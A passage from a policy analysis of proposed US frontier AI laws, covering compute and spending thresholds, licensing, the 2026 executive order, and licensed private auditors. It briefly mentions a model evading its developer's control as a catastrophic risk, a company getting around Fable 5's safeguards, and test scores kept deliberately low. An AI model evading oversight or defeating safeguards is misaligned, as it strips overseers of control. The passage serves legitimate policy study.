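| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Every frontier developer must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. Large developers must also hire an auditor to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, and very large ones must do all of this and have a licensed IVO judge whether their precautions are adequate.

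A company with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending over the latest 36 months passes the revenue test for the top tier but fails the spending test, so it counts as large but not very large. The test applies again on the first day of each month. If the company's spending over the latest 36 months reached $10 billion, it would move to the top tier and have at least 90 days to hire an IVO.

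King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. Under the two-part test, such a company would not even count as large, because that tier also requires revenue, so it would have only the basic reporting duties. King wants either high spending or high revenue to be enough for the top tier. But a big retailer that spent $300 million on a single frontier model would then face the same scrutiny as OpenAI. A test based on spending alone would avoid both problems.

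The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call reported that the draft's tier for large developers began at $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The July text removed the exemption, so even a company with no revenue has some duties once it starts to train a frontier model.

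### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The thresholds are meant to find the developers whose work could cause a catastrophe. The July text sets the level of harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

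- gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

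The single-incident requirement was added after the June draft and could change which harms the law covers. If criminals used a model for a hundred unrelated thefts of $20 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The narrower wording keeps the law focused on disasters and leaves widespread smaller harms to other laws.

### Does training compute track the danger?

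Compute has practical advantages as a trigger for regulation. A developer knows how much it will use before training begins, and a regulator can check the amount against records of chips and electricity. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, finds that computing power is still the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry is small.

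A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies train models above it that are no longer exceptional. The first model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better methods also let developers get the same ability from less computing, so a model below the threshold can match one that was above it a few years earlier.

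Adding a minimum cost doesn't solve this. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Critics warned that these figures would go out of date (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By early 2025, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026). A slightly larger model at that price would have exceeded the compute threshold but cost too little for the bill to cover it. New York removed a similar $100 million minimum from its law in March 2026.

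Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on much of the stronger model's ability. Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes, from patchy evidence, that this can reduce the computing needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten. A fourfold reduction would bring a model that would otherwise need 3 × 10²⁶ operations down to 7.5 × 10²⁵. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March amendments removed that clause too. The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce restricts a dangerous model, the order also applies to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs.

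Developers can also improve a trained model's performance by letting it use more computing for each answer, for instance to reason at length or to make many attempts and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the illustrative example of an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computing per answer. The compute thresholds Ansari compared all ignore computing at the time of use, though he still considers them useful as a first screen. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score that combines the logarithms of training compute and inference compute (what a model uses to answer). A regulator using this score would have to assume some amount of computing per answer, because users can change it after release.

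### The problem of cheap open-weight models

Z.ai's GLM-5, an open-weight model that anyone can download, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. By the standard formula, its initial training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold and about a fifteenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Its open-weight successor, GLM-5.2, is similar in size, as Willison notes. If its initial training was similar too, later training would have to use more than 13 times as much computing as the initial training to bring the total over 10²⁶.

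Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind. A long attack cost an estimated $46 to run, against about $85 for the Anthropic models GLM-5.2 matched. The simulated networks had no active defenders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

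How much this gap matters depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to watch the few companies that develop new abilities first, a model several months behind matters less, and a compute threshold identifies those companies fairly well. But a law meant to control any model that could help someone cause a catastrophe also has to cover models that are behind, and a cheap model can be dangerous while staying far below the threshold. Open weights make this second aim harder, since the developer cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models either.

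### Triggers based on capability or on the company

A capability trigger would apply to any model that can do certain dangerous things, however the developer made it. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a capability-based definition with industry and update it regularly. King would keep the compute threshold but also cover models that score high on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. That would include a distilled model that took little compute to train but performed well enough.

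Tests cannot trigger duties before training because there is no model to test yet. A developer would also have a reason to keep its score low, and testers may miss abilities that users later find. King's combination of compute and tests therefore makes sense, since compute can bring in the largest projects early and tests can add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

Capability thresholds can also be relative. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies agreed to define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) quotes this definition but notes that the term still has no agreed one. A relative definition keeps the number of covered models small without needing updates. But a model that could help build a weapon would no longer be covered as soon as better models appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous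 as before.

A company trigger covers a developer as a whole, usually based on its spending. This suits AI companies because most of their computing goes to experiments rather than final training runs, as Epoch AI's essay points out. Rules on security or internal controls also make more sense for a whole company than for one model. The FRONTIER Act uses company size only to sort developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion but kept every model below 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the Act.

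Spending thresholds in dollars go out of date as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that went to serving customers, which the bill's definition of development spending doesn't mention. But a company whose development spending grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending has, would go from $1 billion to $10 billion in about 20 months. A spending threshold can also miss a small team that distills a dangerous model cheaply, so it can't replace a test of what models can do.

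### Thresholds that can only rise

The July text lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The official must review them at least every two years, and any change takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

This limit is defensible. In The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte said the bill was meant to focus on the largest developers. If more than 200 models pass 10²⁶ by 2030, the official will need to raise the threshold to keep that focus. Start-ups can also plan around a threshold that the official can't lower. Only Congress could extend the law to smaller companies, which guards against an official who wants more power or a large company that wants its rivals regulated.

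King objects that progress may not always require bigger training runs. If a new method let the leading developer build its best model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the law would miss the most important model to cover, and the official could do nothing about it. The bill also requires the official to consider efficiency improvements, which are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold. It is unclear whether the official could even reverse a mistaken increase. King would allow changes in both directions. The EU already lets the Commission amend its thresholds, subject to objections from Parliament and the member states. Congress could limit the risk of overreach by setting a minimum for the threshold.

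### When duties begin

A model goes through several stages before the public can use it, and a law can impose duties at any of them. Before training, the developer plans the run and can estimate its compute. During training, staff can test unfinished versions for new abilities. The developer may then use the model internally, for instance in coding or research, before releasing it.

Rules that begin when a model is released are the easiest to apply, because the product is finished and visible. But they come too late to prevent the theft of a model's weights before release or an accident during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

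The FRONTIER Act imposes duties at every stage. A large developer must register with the Commerce Department before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model. (Some proposals would go further and require permission before training.) The Secretary of Commerce can suspend work on a model during training if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Large developers must normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Any frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or when releasing it. Giving outsiders access mainly to test the model does not count as release.

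The registration rule could let a newcomer finish training its first frontier model before it has to register. A company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts that training, and if it is big enough to count as a large developer, it then has 90 days to register. That may be long enough to finish the run, since Epoch AI's essay uses three months as an example of how long one takes. Congress could close this gap by requiring companies to register when they plan a training run above the threshold.

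After release, a developer that adds a feature or publishes a model's weights must issue another report if the change is significant enough to require a new risk assessment.

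## Government approval before a model is released

Under the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties, a developer decides whether to release its model unless the government steps in. Under licensing, the developer would have to wait for official permission, and the model would remain unreleased if officials did nothing. The United States has long required such permission for new drugs, nuclear plants and aircraft, and supporters of AI licensing often cite them as examples.

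### The application and the evidence

A company first applies for the license and submits evidence that its product is safe. For a new drug, the evidence comes mainly from trials on people, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a trial before it starts. An AI developer might submit its test results, a description of how it trained the model and its safety framework. It might also give officials access to the model so they can run their own tests.

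A drug trial tests whether a fixed dose of a fixed substance does more good than harm to patients with a certain disease. Frontier models don't fit this pattern. People use the same model to fill in tax forms and to look for flaws in software, and nobody can ethically run a trial of whether it helps terrorists spread a virus. The developer may change the model a month later.

Aircraft certification is better suited to products that change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a design, and a manufacturer that modifies the design can apply to amend the certificate instead of starting again. An AI licensing law would need a similar procedure, but that procedure can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017 as an amended version of a design from the 1960s. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the agency about new flight-control software,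 which later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI developer could also pass off a large change as a small update, and officials who rely on the developer's account may not notice.

### The standard and the burden of proof

The law also has to set a standard for how safe a model must be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find "reasonable assurance" that a plant will adequately protect the public. For airliners, any failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours.

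No manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours to check. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the rest. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

The figure of one in 10 billion is correct only if the failures are independent. The comparison with AI fails because someone who wants to get past two safeguards on a model will look for a request that defeats both. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would therefore make the model look much safer than it is.

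Direct testing also has limits. If testers try *n* random attacks and none succeeds, they can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attacks, the rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000, so a million attempts by criminals might succeed nearly 1,000 times. Criminals may also think of attacks that the testers didn't.

When the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, its release depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a license, the applicant has to show that the model is safe enough, so a model with unclear test results can't be released. If the law lets the government stop only models that it can show to be dangerous, a model with the same results can be released. Because AI tests are still rough, many results will be unclear, so the burden of proof may matter more than the exact wording of the standard.

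Developers have good reason to prefer that the government carry the burden of proof. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

### Decision, conditions and appeal

The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application, or six months for urgent ones. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market. The NRC took almost four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. AI developers release new models every few months, so a model would be outdated before a review of that length was finished.

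Congress could set a short deadline and treat a model as approved once the deadline passes. This would protect developers from slow officials, but an understaffed agency would approve models it had never examined. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has a similar weakness, according to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Under the blueprint, the government evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

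Regulators can also approve a product with conditions. The FDA can limit a risky drug to certified pharmacies or require further studies after it goes on sale. An AI regulator might let only security teams use a model for the first month, or require the developer to keep certain safeguards on. Someone then has to check that the company meets the conditions. The NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and some AI bills propose a similar arrangement. But unlike a nuclear plant, which stays in one place and changes slowly, a model can run in many data centers and be altered by its developer overnight.

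A licensing system also needs a procedure for taking licenses away. When the FAA suspends a certificate, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, and the appeal normally puts the suspension on hold. In an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately and the board has 60 days to rule. AI law could copy this for models that run on the developer's own computers. It wouldn't help with open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The decision before release therefore matters most for open-weight models.

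### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licenses for deploying and for training frontier models as one way to enforce safety standards. Safety was high on the political agenda that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the federal government later began to worry more about overregulation.

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for an AI law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework was an outline and did not say how safe a model had to be.

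Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before developers deployed them. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a plan to test models before deciding whether to license them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The department would use the results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress. This would give lawmakers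 better evidence, but they would have to pass another law to act on it.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and developers choose these partners together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for access.

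A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation. The shorter period leaves less time for difficult work, such as testing whether skilled attackers can defeat the safeguards after weeks of trying.

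The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The White House repeated this in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and contrasted the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several gaps in the order. Thirty days may be too short to find the risks, and the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" or provide new money. Because the classified tests measure only hacking ability, a model could be very good at helping someone make a biological weapon and still fall outside the review.

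### How the voluntary review became a form of approval

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used its power over exports and cited national security, but did not disclose the specific reason. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The company and the department then negotiated in private, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted all the restrictions on 30 June.

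According to Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), the trouble began when another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but was treated very differently.

OpenAI also delayed a wide release on 26 June, when it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The company said publicly that this process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Twelve days later, the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release, ending a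 preview with about 20 partners (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The think tank reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. No order required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but the government had just taken its main competitor's models off the market, which gave OpenAI good reason to agree.

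The government's power may be narrower than these events suggest. The directive to Anthropic applied only to foreign nationals, and American users lost access because the company could not tell them from foreign users. A developer that checked its users' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar directive. Officials would then need some other authority to stop a release inside the United States.

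Unlike a real license, the process also has no published standards, firm deadlines or way to appeal. The five senators asked the administration to add these, notify the company and let it offer technical evidence. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated trick for defeating a safeguard from an ability that makes a model too dangerous to release.

Without public rules, it is hard to know whether officials are judging the model or its maker. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a competitor his family had invested in release its own. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts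 and perhaps a congressional veto. The think tank usually sides with Democrats, but the danger would exist under a president of either party.

### Warner's board and Schiff's MONITOR Act

In September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. The coalition also called for more examination of models before deployment and for mandatory independent audits.

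Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days under the executive order. Access alone would not amount to a license, because if the board could only give advice, a developer could still release a model that the board had found to be seriously dangerous.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice. A law could also correct the faults of that practice by setting criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

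Under the MONITOR Act, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would rely on licensed private auditors (IVOs) instead of testing models itself. Schiff had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in his September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The government would not need to hire a large testing staff, but an official who refused a license would have to defend a decision based on the auditors' work.

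### The SAFE AI Act

The other major proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from House Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a draft of the text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills, though they describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system.

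The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC places inspectors at nuclear plants. They would test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people or companies.

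The most unusual part would let CAISI, the government's testing center, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on how much they put into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say it could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on training compute would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability, because inspectors can verify how much compute a developer used. If CAISI allowed training compute to double each year, a developer whose largest run used 2 × 10²⁶ operations could use 4 × 10²⁶ the next year. But capability could still grow faster than compute as training became more efficient. A limit on capability would avoid this problem but would depend on test scores, which developers could deliberately keep low. Developers also can't predict exactly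 how capable a model will be before they train it, so they could exceed the limit by accident.

The draft has a serious timing problem. The Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main safety requirements would begin in July 2028, and developers might have released several more generations of models by then. Agencies need time to hire evaluators and write tests, but Congress could shorten the gap by putting some evaluators in place early and letting them report their findings before the standards are ready.

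In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules. Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use of their systems, which puts much of the burden of proof on the developer. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE draft is the only leading bill with formal support from both parties, though Maloy is so far its only Republican sponsor. They also report that neither these bills nor a revised version of the FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws.

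### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which would itself be unsafe. If thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw in it can affect all of them at once. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues also warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that licensing could protect established companies from competition.

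A high compute threshold addresses part of this objection. If an application cost $20 million, it would add only 2 percent to the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion on AI. Waiting can do more harm than this cost, though. A large company can sell its older models during a two-month review, but a newcomer whose only model is under review has nothing to sell and may run out of money.

A faster approval route for models no more capable than those already on the market would help newcomers. The FDA has a similar route for generic drugs, whose makers can rely on the original drug's trials if they show that their version is equivalent. An AI regulator would still have to test the newcomer's safeguards, because equally capable models can differ greatly in how easily criminals can misuse them.

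### Open-weight and foreign models

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that licensing could work. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a powerful model, and a government would need increasingly intrusive measures to stop all of them. They preferred strengthening defenses against misuse, for instance by fixing vulnerable software and making dangerous biological material harder to order.

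The senators who wrote to the administration worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They said that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June action against Anthropic. The restrictions may not have caused the rise, but they gave foreign customers an obvious reason to look for a second supplier. The senators also reported that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused to help with much of the work. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards rather than a license, but a regulator that required stricter safeguards could make the problem worse.

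Licensing can still be useful if it only gives people time to prepare. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Software companies could use those months to find and fix flaws with the stronger model's help, if the license gave them early access. Sexton recommends giving each model to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first. If defenders also had to wait for a 45-day review, they would lose more than a third of a four-month lead.

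This argument is weaker for dangers that nobody can fix in a few months. Software companies can send out a patch overnight, but a country can't build defenses against a new virus that quickly. For biological risks, a license would help mainly by stopping American companies from publishing dangerous weights, but it would do little to stop foreign developers from publishing similar ones.

### Vague standards and slow agencies

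Guha and colleagues argued that officials cannot license AI sensibly without workable safety criteria, which hardly existed for general-purpose models. The Institute for Security and Technology raised a similar problem with OpenAI's blueprint, whose main requirements depend on evaluation methods that nobody has developed yet. If the law required only that models be "safe", officials could approve or refuse almost anything, and developers would have little idea what to prepare.

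Supporters of licensing can answer that a regulator could start without a complete theory of AI safety, by testing for dangers that can already be measured, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. When an aircraft has a new feature that the FAA's rules don't cover, the agency writes special conditions for it and publishes them, usually for comment, before certifying the aircraft. An AI regulator could do the same when a model shows an unexpected ability, though it would have to work much faster.

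Sexton supports mandatory vetting but acknowledges that agencies can be slow. In June 2026, for example, the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Officials tend to get more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, so they have a reason to be too cautious. Delaying an AI model could hold up medical research or software repairs as well as consumer products. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited and reversible where possible, so that officials must look at the evidence again.

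### Licensing and free speech

In the United States, licensing could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024) that governments could use AI rules to control what people can say and learn. The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares some of this concern and thinks the current administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release.

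American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films, holding that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must be able to rule quickly. If judges applied these requirements to AI models, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and licensing would lose one of its main advantages, which is that developers must prove their models are safe.

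Courts have not settled whether a model, or the text it produces, counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The government could make a similar argument for a license that depended on whether a model could break into computers or help make a weapon. A license that let officials judge a model's opinions would be much harder to defend, so a licensing law would be more likely to survive in court if Congress limited the review to specific physical and cyber dangers and barred officials from considering political views.

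## Private auditors licensed by government

Congress could also license the auditors who check AI models while leaving developers free to release the models. The government would decide which private organizations are competent and independent enough to audit frontier developers, and each developer would have to hire one of them. Supporters hope this would bring expert scrutiny without creating a large testing agency or giving officials a veto over every release.

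### The theory of regulatory markets

Under this proposal, companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislators and officials know too little about AI to write good detailed rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public.

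Government sets the outcome it wants and lets private regulators, which compete for clients, choose the methods. Suppose the target for self-driving cars is at most one serious crash per 10 million miles. One private regulator might test cars on a closed track, while another analyzes data from every trip. Officials count the serious crashes, so they don't need to know in advance which method is better. If the cars tested on the track crash twice as often as the target allows, their regulator can lose its license.

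American law already uses private testers in some fields. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognizes private laboratories that certify electrical equipment for workplaces. Those laboratories test against fixed standards, whereas the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's scheme would also compete to invent better tests. Such competition is attractive for AI because any test Congress wrote into law would soon be out of date.

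### From California to Congress

State Senator Jerry McNerney brought the idea to California's legislature in 2025 with SB 813. The early version would have let the state attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This gave companies a reason to take part, but it could also have reduced victims' chances of compensation if the certifier missed a problem.

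In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed laws that created a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that his office described the laws as the country's first standards for independent AI audits. Virginia also has a law on IVOs, but it imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

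The nonprofit Fathom, which backed SB 813, has supported the same design in Congress. It praised the FRONTIER Act for setting "one public standard" while letting licensed organizations compete to improve their methods. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote for the June draft, calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They could pay more than a government agency and hire faster, but they would still depend on a federal office for their licenses.

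### Applying for a federal license

That office would belong to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the July bill creates in one line of its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an organization that wanted to become an IVO would submit a plan covering:

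- the tests, measurements and methods it would use to judge a developer
- how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer had made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies changed
- any subcontractors it wanted to use
- the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work

To grant the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

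The second finding may be hard to make honestly, because applicants would lack the same evaluation methods that the Institute for Security and Technology found missing from OpenAI's blueprint. A strict official might refuse every applicant, while a more practical one might license the applicant with the best available plan and require improvements, although that plan would fall short of what "ensure" means.

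### Hiring an IVO and giving it access

Only very large developers, the bill's top tier, would have to hire an IVO. The requirement would take effect one year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO that could take on a client, or 90 days after a developer reached that size, whichever was later.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the first IVO got its license at the end of September 2027, the companies would have until the end of September 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029. The bill sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to license anyone, so a lack of suitable applicants could indefinitely postpone the companies' duty to hire an IVO.

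Once hired, the IVO would examine the developer's safety framework, how managers made decisions, and how staff monitored risks and responded to those they found. The review would cover internal use as well as public release. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems. The developer could impose narrowly tailored security rules to protect trade secrets, and the IVO would have to describe in its report any serious limit on its access.

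Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, doubts that giving auditors access is enough without records made as events happen. An auditor who asks in June why a company released a model in January may hear a tidier account than staff would have written in January. The bill requires companies and IVOs to keep each report and its supporting material for at least five years, but it doesn't specify which decisions a developer must record at the time.

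### Reports and warnings

The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate a softer version before the government saw the findings. The report would list the weaknesses the IVO found and recommend fixes, and the IVO's lead assessor would sign a statement that it was accurate and left out nothing important.

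If a developer receives an IVO's report on 1 March, it must tell the IVO by 15 March what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and must publish the report with sensitive parts removed. Because the IVO only recommends fixes, a developer that rejected one would mainly have to say so openly.

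If an IVO concluded between reports that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had shown a new ability, it would have to notify the government and the company within seven days. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order to restrict the model.

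The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat an IVO's work and check its findings before anything went wrong. A second IVO could carry out this assessment.

### Losing the license, and protection from lawsuits

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on finding that an IVO:

- submitted a materially misleading or inaccurate plan
- departed from its plan so far that it could not do its job properly
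- lost its independence from the AI industry
- verified models that did not reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation
- relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete
- failed to meet its other duties under the law

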